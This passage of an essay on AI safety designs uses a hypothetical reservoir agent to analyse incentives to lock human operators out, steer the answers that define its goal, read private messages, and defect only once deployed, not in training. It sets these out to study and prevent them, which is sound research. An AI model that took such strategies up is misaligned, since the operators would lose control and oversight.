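*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical agent with much broader ignorance. The agent holds beliefs over a countable set of possible worlds. At each step it considers the most probable worlds that together make up a fraction β of its belief, say 95%, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. It can also hand the decision to a mentor, who may be a human, and tends to do so when the mentor might do much better. Over time, the chance that it asks the mentor falls to zero, and its performance at least approaches the mentor's.

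Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. Among the possible worlds is one that matches the real world exactly until E occurs, after which reward is zero forever. Nothing the agent has seen counts against that world. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in the set, so causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks something else or leaves the choice to the mentor. The probability that it never causes E first is at least

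1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

where w(μ) is the agent's initial belief in the true world μ, and c_E is the prior weight of the zero-reward world relative to it.

If nobody had ever locked the reservoir's operators out, this agent would probably not be the first to do it. Unlike a penalty on variance, this protection does not require anyone to define a lockout in advance. But it ends once there is a precedent, even if a mentor only locked the operators out briefly for maintenance, and it also obstructs harmless events that have no precedent. The theorem holds for events within a limit on computational complexity, and the agent is intractable except with very simple sets of worlds. Cohen and Hutter ran no experiments.

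### Asking about the goal, or steering the answer

Suppose the reservoir's operators want either water for the farms downstream or a full reservoir for the summer, and the agent considers the two goals equally likely. It can release the water, hold it, or release some and hold the rest. It can also give up 5 to ask the operators which goal they have, then act on the answer. As before, the example and its numbers are not from a published source.

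| Action | If they want release | If they want storage | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Hold | 20 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Split | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Ask, then choose | 95 | 75 | 85 | 75 |

A worst-case agent deals with its uncertainty by consulting people, which is the behaviour the design is meant to produce. An agent using worst-quarter CVaR does the same, because the two criteria are equivalent when there are only two equally likely goals.

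Now suppose the agent can influence the answer, perhaps by describing the farms' troubles and leaving out the summer forecast. If the answer is only evidence about what the operators want, the agent learns nothing from an answer it has dictated. It would still have to split the water and end up with 50, so it asks honestly. But if its goal is by definition whatever the operators say, it can guarantee 95 by steering them towards release.

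A risk-neutral agent would also steer the answer, since 95 beats the honest average of 85. Risk aversion strengthens the motive, because the worst-case agent would give up as much as 20 to control the answer, while the risk-neutral agent would give up at most 10. An agent designed to dislike uncertainty about its goal can reduce that uncertainty by controlling what the goal is.

### Learning that the agent cannot influence

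Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, state a condition that rules this out. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on the environment, and the agent's actions affect only what it finds out. After any history h, its belief in a goal G must have the form

P(G | h) = Σ_μ P(G | μ) · P(μ | h)

where μ ranges over possible environments. The term P(G | μ) is fixed in advance, so the agent can change its evidence about μ but not the link between μ and the goal.

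The running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Becoming a banker is worth 10 and becoming a doctor is worth 1. If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact about the world. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker condition, under which a learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the goal it expects to learn on average. This is not enough to prevent manipulation, especially by an agent that uses a risk measure. Their agents maximise expected reward, so the following case extends their analysis. Suppose the operators will want release in a wet season and storage in a dry one, that the seasons are equally likely, and that a wet season adds 20 to the return and a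 dry one subtracts 20. An agent that asks the operators what they want gets 115 in a wet season and 55 in a dry one. If it could reverse their preferences before the season began, it would get 95 or 75. Each goal would still have even odds and the average would still be 85, so a risk-neutral agent would gain nothing. But the worst case would rise from 55 to 75, which a risk-averse agent would prefer, so its learning process needs to meet the full condition.

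Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. Suppose an agent is meant to pursue whatever goal someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. Under the counterfactual version, it pursues the goal that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but this doesn't change what the person would have written.

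They tested a version of this on a small grid. The counterfactual goal was the career the mother would have named if the agent had gone straight to her. When both parents would have said "doctor", an ordinary agent avoided asking. Its goal stayed an even mixture of the two careers, so it took the banker's money for a nominal 4.9, which was worth −0.1 by the correct standard. The counterfactual agent took the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When all combinations of answers were equally likely, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. Judged by the mother's answer, it averaged 2.45, while the counterfactual agent averaged 5.0.

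This condition makes the learning process less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". The designers must therefore settle in advance what counts as asking, who counts as a parent and which counterfactual to use. If they tie the reservoir agent's goal to what the operators would have wanted in March, the agent has no reason to manipulate the operators in July. But if a drought makes the operators change their minds in July, the agent treats the change only as evidence about what they would have wanted in March. The condition also applies only to how the agent learns its goal, so it doesn't stop an agent that already knows the goal from locking people out to achieve it.

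### Intrusive ways of learning

Even an agent that wants an honest answer may get it in a way people would object to. In the example, the worst-case agent would give up as much as 25 to learn the goal, because knowing it would raise the agent's worst-case payoff from 55 to 80 before that loss is subtracted. If reading the operators' private messages lowers its payoff by 2 and reveals as much as asking, the agent reads them. A risk-neutral agent would give up as much as 30 to learn the goal, so risk aversion doesn't cause this behavior, but the design does nothing to restrain it.

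In Depeweg and colleagues' work on active learning, where a program chooses what data to collect next, the most informative observation is the one with the highest epistemic uncertainty. The same quantity can therefore serve as a penalty when an agent acts and as a guide when it investigates. In tests on three toy problems, choosing data this way clearly beat choosing by total uncertainty on two and did about as well on the third. An agent that used this method on people would investigate most closely those it understood least. Restricting the agent to approved questions would help, but the restriction would have to come from outside the risk measure.

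### People the agent does not yet understand

The reservoir agent left the operators alone because it treated their choices as chance with known odds. Suppose instead that they follow a fixed rule, contributing either +40 every day or −40 every day, and the agent doesn't know which. The total variance of waiting is unchanged, but the operators' part of it now comes from the agent's ignorance.

| Option | Score when the operators' odds are known | Score when their fixed rule is unknown |
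|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 68 |
| Spillway | 95 | 63 |
| Reserve | 90 | 82 |
| Lockout | 95 | 95 |
| Bypass | 95 | 95 |

In this case, the design strengthens the motive it was meant to remove. The agent now chooses lockout or bypass, and lockout beats the reserve by 13 points, compared with 7 under the ordinary risk score, because the new score no longer penalizes lockout for the weather.

If the agent can first watch the operators for a day and discover their rule, it prefers to do so. It then waits if they contribute +40 and locks them out if they contribute −40, because locking them out gives 95 and waiting gives 60. This plan scores about 107, before subtracting anything for the day spent watching. Once the agent knows the rule, uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to take control, but it can now tell which operators reduce the average return.

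People's behaviour falls somewhere between a coin toss and a fixed rule, and how much of it counts as chance rather than ignorance depends on the model. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces aleatoric uncertainty in reinforcement learning to random rewards, random transitions and randomness in the policy. As with the split between human and environment noise, better data about people changes what counts as chance. The operators' diaries, for example, would let the agent learn about some behaviour that had seemed random, so its aversion to ignorance would then apply to that behaviour.

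### Caution that fades

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that applies CVaR to its beliefs about the environment at every step and takes a plain average over outcomes within each possible environment. They prove that the agent's caution about ignorance shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. This is an advantage for their purpose, because an agent that has learned its environment no longer gives up reward unnecessarily.

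In their formula, chance still affects the penalty indirectly. The penalty grows with the random variation in the next state's value, because an agent learns more slowly from noisy results. In the reservoir example, suppose the agent knows the size of each swing but not its average, and has N days of observations that happen to average out to zero. With a variance penalty, the uncertainty about each average is the daily variance divided by N. Waiting then scores 100 − 40/N and lockout scores 95 − 8/N, so lockout scores higher through the sixth day and waiting scores higher after that. But an agent that considers only its current score would lock the operators out on the first day and never make the observations that would have changed its choice.

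An agent cautious only about ignorance has no caution left once it knows the odds, however bad the possible outcomes. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes a simulated car that can take a safe detour or a shortcut through three hazardous squares. The shortcut is better on average but ends in a crash in about 27% of drives. While the car has little data about the hazards, caution about ignorance is enough to keep it on the detour. Once it knows the crash rate, only a CVaR penalty on chance keeps it there, so an agent cautious only about ignorance would start taking the shortcut. Adding the penalty on chance would keep the car safe, but in the reservoir example the same penalty would again give the agent a reason to lock the operators out.

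## Judging actions as if they could not change what people do

An agent can count human unpredictability fully as a risk and still gain nothing by suppressing it. This happens when its designers have it judge every option as if people will act as they would have if it had taken a default action (usually doing nothing). Hedging still improves the agent's score, because it protects the agent from whatever people do. Locking people out costs money without improving the score, because the calculation leaves out the resulting change in their behaviour.

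### Three meanings of "conditioning on human actions"

A designer might describe this as conditioning on human actions, but that phrase can mean at least three things.

The agent could filter its data to cases in which people acted in a certain way, such as days when the operators contributed +40. But this also selects for whatever is correlated with that action. In the earlier variant where the operators always offset the weather, they contribute +40 only in bad weather, so waiting returns exactly 120 on every selected day.

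If the agent's model instead fixes the action by intervention, it sets H to +40 and leaves the weather alone. In the same variant, waiting then returns 120 or 160, because the weather can still be good or bad.

The third method is to work out what the operators would have done under the default action, here waiting, and score every option using those choices. The agent doesn't know what they would have done, so it keeps the whole distribution, +40 or −40 with even odds. The table gives the risk scores in the original example, with λ = 0.02.

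| Option | Only days when H = +40 | H fixed at 0 | H as it would be if the agent waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 132 | 92 | 60 |
| Spillway | 135 | 95 | 63 |
| Reserve | 108 | 88 | 80 |
| Lockout | undefined | 87 | 55 |
| Bypass | 87 | 87 | 87 |

Filtering gives no score for lockout, since the operators never contribute +40 when they can't act. It also removes human variance, because everyone does the same thing on the days that remain. Fixing H removes human variance too and gives the same scores as counting only environment noise as risk, so the agent again does nothing about the operators' swings.

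Only the third method leaves the agent exposed to those swings but gives it no credit for ending them. Lockout scores 55 because the agent gives up 5 and then evaluates the result as if the operators were still at the gates. If bypass is unavailable, the agent hedges by holding the reserve, which it never did under the first design.

This method also removes a motive for lockout that splitting the variance does not. When the operators contributed −50 or +30, lockout raised the average outcome, so even a risk-neutral agent preferred it. Under the third method, lockout scores 45 and waiting scores 50. Whatever the operators' average or spread, the two calculations differ only in the 5 subtracted for lockout, so lockout always scores lower. The agent also gains nothing by forcing shut a gate that lets in weather risk, because it would evaluate the result as if people still opened the gate half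 the time.

### Causal influence diagrams and control incentives

The third method comes from work on the incentives that a decision problem gives an agent. Carey, Langlois and colleagues set out the main ideas in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), using the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. They start from a structural causal model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and its own random noise. In the example, putting the lecture online changes attendance, and both affect test results.

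An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant, or with the value the variable would have in another hypothetical situation. For example, the model can calculate what the test results would be if the lecture were not online but attendance were what it would be if the lecture were online. This isolates the part of the effect that passes through attendance. The reservoir calculation likewise takes the operators' choices from the case where the agent waits and combines them with the costs and hedges of the option the agent is considering.

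A causal influence diagram adds the decision-maker. It is a graph with arrows from causes to effects and no loops, in which some nodes are the agent's decisions, others are its utilities and the rest are ordinary facts. Carey and colleagues say that a variable X has a control incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation the agent could face and some alternative decision d for which

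E[U_{X_d} | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

U is total utility, and X_d is the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. The left side keeps the agent's actual decision but gives X the value it would have had under the other decision. If that changes expected utility, the decision's effect on X matters to the agent.

A diagram allows a control incentive on a variable X exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to utility. The lecturer can have a control incentive on attendance but not on student illness, which affects attendance but which the lecturer can't influence. Under an older definition, an agent had an incentive to control X whenever it would benefit from being able to set X at will. A chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

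In the reservoir diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through H to the return. Without bypass, lockout is the best option for an ordinary risk-averse agent. Its risk score, used here in place of expected utility, falls from 87 to 55 when H is given the values it would have had under waiting, so the agent has a control incentive on H.

This analysis depends on the diagram having the right arrows. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which uses the fuller name "instrumental control incentive", compares two diagrams of a situation in which X affects utility. Only the diagram that includes this effect as an arrow shows the incentive. A designer who forgot that the agent could influence the operators would draw a diagram of the reservoir that looked safe, and would miss the danger.

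### The path-specific objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned this analysis into a training objective. The paper divides the world into robust state, which the agent may use freely, and delicate state, which it should not use as a means to an end. State is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs may qualify, and so may a market price, since deliberately moving a price can be illegal. The operators' choices also qualify, because the operators open the gates for reasons that the agent's return does not include.

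The objective takes four steps:

1. Choose a default action ā for the present decision and a policy π for the agent's later actions.
2. Work out how the delicate state Z would develop under the default action. Call this Z_ā.
3. For each candidate action a, calculate utility with the delicate state held at Z_ā and the rest of the world responding to a.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected utility in that calculation.

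Apart from a constant that is the same for every action, the agent maximises the average of

U_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε)

where ε stands for all the random noise in the world. In the diagram, this amounts to deleting the arrows through which the agent's actions, directly or through the robust state, affect the delicate state. No path then runs from the decision through Z to utility. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z in this modified diagram, which is the one its objective reflects.

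The first test is a small grid in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If the designers wanted pushing to carry a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent's true score is −1 and the path-specific agent's is 1.

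The path-specific agent still responds to the actual state of the world. When the researchers made each action random 10% of the time, the agent sometimes pushed the person in by accident, then deliberately took the short path. It averaged 0.9 by the designers' standard. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases, although the objective gives the agent no reason to pull the person out. Similarly, a reservoir agent that found its operators already locked out would have no reason to give anything up to let them back in.

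Several earlier proposals fit this framework. In one, the counterfactual goal-learning of Armstrong and colleagues, the agent pursues the goal someone would have written down if nobody had switched the agent on. The delicate state in this proposal is the process that determines the agent's goal.

### Adding risk aversion

Farquhar and colleagues work with expected return. Applying a risk measure to the same counterfactual outcomes is an extension with no published source:

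score(a) = ρ_ε[U_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε)]

Exponential utility requires only a small change, because the agent already maximises an average and the designer only has to define utility as −exp(−aR), where a is the risk-aversion coefficient. A variance penalty or CVaR requires the whole distribution of counterfactual returns. All three measures agree on the reservoir. Lockout's worst-quarter CVaR falls from 75 to 35 and its exponential score falls from 87.7 to 64.1, each exactly 5 below the corresponding score for waiting. The other four options keep their original scores.

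Risk aversion makes the estimate of Z_ā more demanding. Farquhar and colleagues suggest getting an estimate by simulating a trustworthy default policy, using a rule for how the delicate state tends to change, or holding that state at its current value. The last is a reasonable shortcut when the state changes little, but holding the operators at one value would remove their variance from the calculation, and the agent would stop hedging against them.

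The designer also needs to know how the operators' behaviour depends on the weather, not just how much it varies. If the operators always offset the weather, waiting returns 80 or 120 and scores 92. The reserve, which costs 10 and halves both swings, returns 80 or 100 and scores 88, so the agent should wait. Suppose the designer estimates the operators' behaviour correctly but treats it as independent of the weather. Waiting then appears to score only 60, against 80 for the reserve and 87 for the bypass. The agent builds the bypass, or holds the reserve if it can't build one, and both are worse than waiting. For a return that is a simple sum, a risk-neutral agent can ignore the link between operators and weather, because the link doesn't change the average.

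In general, no experiment can measure path-specific effects that extend over more than one time step, because that would require observing the same world under two different actions. Farquhar and colleagues note that a simulation can determine these effects under further assumptions. The designer must also decide which variables to include, observe at least part of the delicate state, and decide on ethical grounds what counts as delicate.

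The choice of default needs its own justification. If the designers chose lockout as the default, perhaps because they installed the agent while the operators were away, H would be zero in every calculation. The agent would score opening the spillway at 95 and open it, although the true score with the operators back at the gates is 63.

### Bypass, or making people's choices irrelevant

All of this protects the operators' choices but not the influence of those choices on anything else. Bypass scores 87 and the reserve scores 80, so the agent builds the bypass whenever it can.

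The theory permits this because bypass affects the return without passing through H. The agent has changed how the return depends on the operators' decisions without changing the decisions. A commenter raised the same problem in the discussion of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a related proposal described below. Someone is about to press button A or button B, and the agent swaps the wiring. This reverses the effect of the person's choice without influencing which button they press.

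The obvious fix is to mark the operators' influence as delicate too. Let G be the amount their decisions contribute to the return, and hold G at the ±40 it would have been if the agent had waited. Bypass then scores 55, the same as lockout. But the reserve halves the operators' effect on the return, and under the same rule it should get no credit for that. Its score falls to 56, and the agent opens the spillway, which scores 63 but does not reduce the variance from the operators' decisions.

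The reserve cuts the operators' effect in half and bypass cuts it to zero, so it is hard to write a rule about effects on the return that allows one and forbids the other. A designer could instead draw the line at an earlier effect of the operators' decisions. If those decisions are supposed to determine the river's level, the designer can mark that level as delicate. The agent could then store water for its own use, but it would get no credit for diverting the river around the gates. This requires someone to decide which consequences of a decision belong to the person who makes it. An operator who wanted a say in how much water the farms get would not be satisfied with controlling only the river's level.

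### Removing a motive does not prevent side effects

An agent with no reason to influence people may still influence them while pursuing something else. Suppose filling the reserve floods the only road to the gates, so the operators can't get to work. The objective still scores the reserve at 80 and neither rewards nor penalizes the agent for keeping the operators away, so the agent fills the reserve.

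It also ignores reactions that would hurt its own results. If the operators resented the reserve and began to swing by 100 instead of 40, the reserve's true score would be 38, well below the score for waiting. The agent would still calculate 80, because it assumes that people behave as they would have if it had waited. An ordinary risk-averse agent would avoid provoking the operators.

Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if behaviour with no motive to change it is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Their objective makes the agent safe only if the state is stable. Researchers can prove that a state is unstable by finding an example, but proving that one is stable is an open problem.

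Their second experiment used an unstable environment in which simulated recommendation systems chose articles for ten types of user, and users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty to the platform as robust, since a good service may reasonably earn loyalty. They compared ordinary training with three versions of the path-specific objective, using 100 random seeds.

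All three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. The version that simulated a default policy did slightly better than the others. Some drift remained because users came to like whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often. The objective removed the recommenders' incentive to shift users' preferences, but accurate recommendations still shifted them as a side effect.

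### When a model cannot separate people from their circumstances

Farquhar and colleagues connect instability to a problem that Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised in 2021. If a delicate variable carries information about an agent's utility, the agent may systematically influence that variable even without an incentive to do so. Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players and whose goal is to get them to buy expensive items.

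In the first version, the game can send in a strong opponent with a longsword or an equally strong one with a flashy sword that costs more but works no better. Players who lose to the flashy sword overrate it and buy it. The designers remove the game's motive to mislead players by having it predict purchases from players' original opinions of the items. Players know at first that the swords are equally good, so the game predicts that they will buy the cheaper one whichever opponent they face.

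In the second version, the flashy item is a mace. Players who face it come to overrate maces but also start learning how to fight with one, so their opinion and skill now change together.

| Opponent | Player's opinion | Player's skill | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Items equally good | Sword | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace better | Mace | Mace |
| Mace, with original opinion | Items equally good | Mace | Never observed |

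The counterfactual objective depends on the last row, which cannot be learned from the data. The game's model could learn that either opinion or skill drives purchases, since both explanations fit every observed case. If it has learned that opinion does, it predicts a longsword and the method works. If it has learned that skill does, it predicts a mace, and the game pushes the mace just as it would have without the safeguard.

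The reservoir example has the same gap, because nobody has ever observed a day when the operators were locked out and still contributed +40. Lockout's score of 55 comes from applying the formula 100 + W + H, less the cost, to a situation that cannot occur. A learned model might instead represent returns on lockout days as 95 + W, without H. That model would fit the data equally well, but it would give lockout its old score of 87 and treat it exactly like bypass.

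Researchers who had developed the theory of control incentives accepted much of this. They replied that a variable is not safe from influence just because the agent has no incentive to control it, and that they had added the word "instrumental" to separate control as a means from control as a side effect. The response was that correlated variables are more dangerous than this suggests, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating people. That seems right about the mace, since a careless side effect would not reliably favour the more profitable opponent.

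Koen Holtman, who had developed similar counterfactual designs, proposed treating the player's skill counterfactually too. The game would then predict purchases from the player's original opinion and original skill. Designers could do the same for other correlated variables, though Holtman warned that each addition makes the agent worse at its job. He prefers to say that such methods suppress an incentive rather than remove it.

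He also gave a case in which the method helps. A site shows five posts in a row, and a reader leaves at the first one they don't click. Readers click a cat post half the time. They click a first panda post 40% of the time, but anyone who does becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore average 2 clicks, and five cat posts average about 0.97. A site that predicts clicks from readers' original tastes estimates about 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it shows cats.

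### LCDT: an agent that assumes it cannot influence others

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* applies a similar cut to every agent. Causal decision theory, or CDT, recommends the action with the best causal consequences. LCDT, or "lonely" CDT, does the same after cutting the last link in every path from the agent's decision to any other agent's decision, including the agent's own later ones. The agent then predicts how others would act on average, given a fixed prior, or set of probabilities, for its own present choice.

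This differs from the path-specific objective, which uses one default action. In the reservoir, suppose the agent's prior gives lockout a probability p and it uses the risk score, again an extension of the proposal. For every option, it then assumes that the operators are absent with probability p. Leaving bypass aside, the scores are:

- Wait: 60 + 32p
- Spillway: 63 + 32p
- Reserve: 80 + 8p
- Lockout: 55 + 32p

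Lockout is never the best option, but the agent switches from the reserve to the spillway once p exceeds about 0.71, because it expects its own lockout to have removed most of the human variance. According to the proposal, the prior makes no difference in its test problems but can matter when an agent and the people it affects both influence a later outcome, as they do here.

LCDT is meant to prevent deception. Its designers doubt that anyone can define deception precisely enough to forbid it, so they propose a broader restriction that covers it. An agent that assumes it cannot change what people do has no reason to mislead them. In one test problem, the agent earns utility for matching a person's choice in each of several rounds. The last round is worth the most, and the person will copy the agent's answer in it if the agent got every earlier round wrong. A CDT agent gets the earlier rounds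 wrong on purpose so that the person will copy it in the last. An LCDT agent assumes its wrong answers cannot affect the person, so it matches every choice it can.

In another problem, an agent cannot tell whether it is in training, where an overseer watches it, or in deployment. If it defects in training, it earns 1 and stops. If it cooperates in training, it moves on and may earn 4 by defecting in deployment. An LCDT agent always defects. This is the desired result because the overseer sees the bad behaviour in training and can correct it, whereas a deceptive agent would wait until deployment to defect.

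The restriction greatly limits what the agent can do. According to *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, it cannot even ask someone to open a door, because it expects the request to have no effect. If a person grades its answers, it is indifferent between them. At the reservoir, it would see no point in warning the operators about a flood. The proposal therefore recommends LCDT mainly for predicting what some other system would do. The main example is HCH, an imagined setup where a person answers questions by consulting simulated people, who can consult others in turn. A CDT agent might alter its model of HCH to make the answers easier to predict, but an LCDT agent would see no benefit in doing so.

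#### False beliefs

One commenter on the proposal described an agent that can burn a kite someone is flying. The agent must assume that burning the kite has no effect on what that person does next. If its prior gives burning a 10% chance, then even after burning the kite, it expects a 90% chance that the person can still fly it. Another commenter pictured the person miming with a rope that has nothing on the end. Almost any action changes what somebody can do next, so the agent's predictions will often describe impossible situations.

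One defender was willing to accept this. The agent learns from an accurate model of the world and ignores the links only when it decides, so it knows about its influence but doesn't act on it. The same commenter replied that the agent would then trade arbitrarily large harm to people for a tiny gain elsewhere, and might delete itself to free disk space. The defender answered that such behaviour would at least appear in training, where designers could correct it. This is a reasonable argument for using the method to expose bad behaviour, but a poor one for leaving an LCDT agent in charge of a reservoir, because the first serious harm may come in a situation that training never covered.

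#### Planning

Because LCDT cuts the links from the agent's present decision to its later ones, the agent plans around what its prior predicts it will do later. An agent that expects to do nothing after the present step won't begin a task that needs two steps, but one that expects to carry on may start a long project, such as building a factory, and rely on its later self to finish. According to the LCDT proposal, long-term plans remain possible whenever no other agent is in the causal path. Designers would therefore have to choose between a prior that makes the agent nearly useless for extended work and one that allows the long-term planning they meant to restrict.

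#### Identifying agents

An LCDT agent has to identify which parts of its model are agents. According to the proposal, LCDT's guarantees disappear if the model represents a person as a collection of mechanisms, none of which counts as an agent on its own. The LCDT agent could then look for inputs to a human nervous system that produce convenient outputs, without recognising that it was influencing anyone. A system trained on human writing might learn the concept of an agent by itself, and a broad definition of "agent" would be safer than a narrow one.

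But a broad definition causes a problem for the proposal's main use. A simulation of HCH accurate enough to be useful would probably contain parts that count as agents. An LCDT agent would assume it could not influence those parts, so it would misjudge any adjustment to its simulation that worked through them. A defender called this "a real concern" and suggested that the agent might simulate HCH by other means, but admitted that it might be impossible to do so efficiently.

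## Measuring risk against what would have happened without the agent

Instead of ignoring its influence on people, an agent could treat that influence as a risk. It compares each option with what would have happened under the default action, given the same weather and operators with the same dispositions, and applies its risk measure to the difference:

score(a) = ρ(R_a − R_ā)

R_a is the return from action a, and R_ā is the return from the default action ā. Variance the agent doesn't affect appears in both returns and cancels. If the agent removes a source of variance, that variance appears in only one of the returns, so it counts as risk the agent created.

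Philosophers call this attitude difference-making risk aversion. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) discusses the example of a donor with $1,000 and two promising charities, each with an even chance of doing no good. Splitting the money might halve the chance that the gift achieves nothing, which appeals to someone averse to risk in the difference they make, even if one charity is better on average.

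The idea of using this attitude to make AI safer comes from a comment in an online discussion of risk-averse AI. One participant had objected that the plans an AI found least risky could still be bad for people. Another suggested making the AI risk-averse about the difference between its action and a safe default, to make inaction more attractive. The comment gave no worked example, but we can use the reservoir. With waiting as the default and λ = 0.02, the scores are:

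| Option | Equally likely differences from waiting | Variance | Risk score | Worst-quarter CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spillway | −25, 15 | 400 | −13 | −25 |
| Reserve | −40, −20, 0, 20 | 500 | −20 | −40 |
| Lockout | −45, 35 | 1,600 | −37 | −45 |
| Bypass | −45, 35 | 1,600 | −37 | −45 |

The agent leaves the operators alone and, unlike the path-specific agent, doesn't build the bypass either. But it also refuses to use the spillway or the reserve. If the agent opens the spillway and the weather turns out well, it loses 25, and the score counts that possible loss as risk.

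The agent would be least willing to guard against the worst floods. If the weather swung by 200 instead of 20, opening the spillway would score −805. The agent would also withhold help that the operators wanted, because advice that let them halve their own swing without giving anything up would score −8.

### Protection that depends on being unpredictable

The design discourages some control that a risk-neutral agent would choose. In the earlier variant where the operators contribute −50 or +30, lockout scores −27, and the agent would lock the operators out only if they lowered the return by more than 37 on average.

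That protection comes entirely from the operators' variance, so people who behave reliably get less of it than people who behave erratically. If the operators always contributed −6, lockout would improve the return by exactly 1 every time, and the agent would choose it.

The agent may also steer people instead of excluding them. If it could give up 5 to make the operators contribute +40 every time, the outcome would differ from waiting by −5 or +75, giving a score of 3. A worst-quarter CVaR agent would decline because its score would be −5. But it would also steer them if doing so required no sacrifice and brought even a small extra benefit.

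### The default can entrench control

Suppose the agent already controls the gates and the default is to leave things as they are. Handing control back adds H to the outcome. The average doesn't change, but the difference from the default has a variance of 1,600, so handing control back scores −32 and the agent keeps control. An ordinary risk-averse agent also scores 32 lower if it hands control back. The new design therefore helps only if people have control to begin with.

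The designers could define the default as the world in which the agent never took control. Keeping control would then score −32 and handing it back would score zero. But an agent that updates its default as it goes may reverse its judgement. If it locks the operators out by accident, the original default gives it a reason to let them back in, and the updated default gives it an equally strong reason not to. The online comment noted that such an agent may lack a single consistent utility function over time, and so might modify itself or build a successor to restore consistency. Designers of impact penalties also have to choose whether to compare outcomes with the starting state, with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, or with what would happen if it did not act now.

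A protective default works better in the reservoir example. If the default is to hold the reserve, waiting and holding both score zero, while the other three options score −5. Any greater aversion to risk makes the agent hold the reserve. But the designers, rather than the agent, have worked out which precaution to take.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make a similar choice when they measure harm. They suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent medical decision with a standard clinical policy. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) also defines harm relative to a default that varies with context, and holds that anyone who claims harm must justify their default. For the reservoir agent, justifying the default would require settling who is entitled to control the gates.

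### Comparing outcomes that cannot both happen

To score an option, the agent needs to know more than how that option and the default each turn out. The variance of the difference is

Var(R_a − R_ā) = Var(R_a) + Var(R_ā) − 2 · Cov(R_a, R_ā)

The last term, the covariance, depends on whether the two actions would tend to have good results in the same circumstances. Nobody can observe this directly, because the agent cannot both wait and lock the operators out on the same day.

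Suppose researchers randomly assign waiting and lockout to different days and find that waiting returns 40, 80, 120 or 160 and lockout returns 75 or 115. These results are consistent with any lockout score from −85 to −21. The score is highest if lockout does badly on the days when waiting would also have done badly, and lowest if it does badly on the days when waiting would have done well. Calculating the true score of −37 requires knowing that both returns depend on the same weather.

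Medical and social experiments have the same problem. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) examines the average effect of a policy on the people it affects worst. In its simplest example, the outcomes with and without treatment are normally distributed, each with variance 1, and have correlation ρ. The average effect on the worst-affected tenth is the overall average minus 1.75√(2 − 2ρ). If the overall average is zero, that figure could be anywhere from 0 to −3.5, and a randomised experiment would produce the same data whatever the value of ρ.

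In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) consider losses that depend on what would have happened under other actions as well as on what did happen. They show that, even with randomised data, researchers can always tell which policy has the lower expected loss only if the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on one potential outcome, plus a part that is the same for every action. A plain difference in returns meets this condition. A squared difference doesn't, because it multiplies the two returns together, and neither does exponential utility applied to the difference. The agent's risk aversion therefore makes its score impossible to learn from separate experiments.

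Better records can narrow the range. Kallus derives bounds from facts about people recorded before treatment. In the reservoir example, a record of each day's weather fixes lockout's score at −37, because the return under lockout is then known exactly. With the same record, the reserve's score could still be anywhere between −84 and −20. To find the true score of −20, the agent must also know that the reserve halves the effect of whatever the operators would have done anyway, and that knowledge has to come from a causal model.

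Richens and colleagues also require a causal model for their objective, which subtracts a penalty for expected harm from a person's utility. Harm is the amount by which the person does worse than under the default. In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but 10% of patients given the second treatment die from it when they would have survived untreated. The harm penalty counts only losses, whereas a variance penalty on the difference from the default also counts unexpected gains.

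### The case against difference-making risk aversion

Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude is incompatible with pure benevolence, by which they mean preferring whatever makes the world better. Their first argument has two premises:

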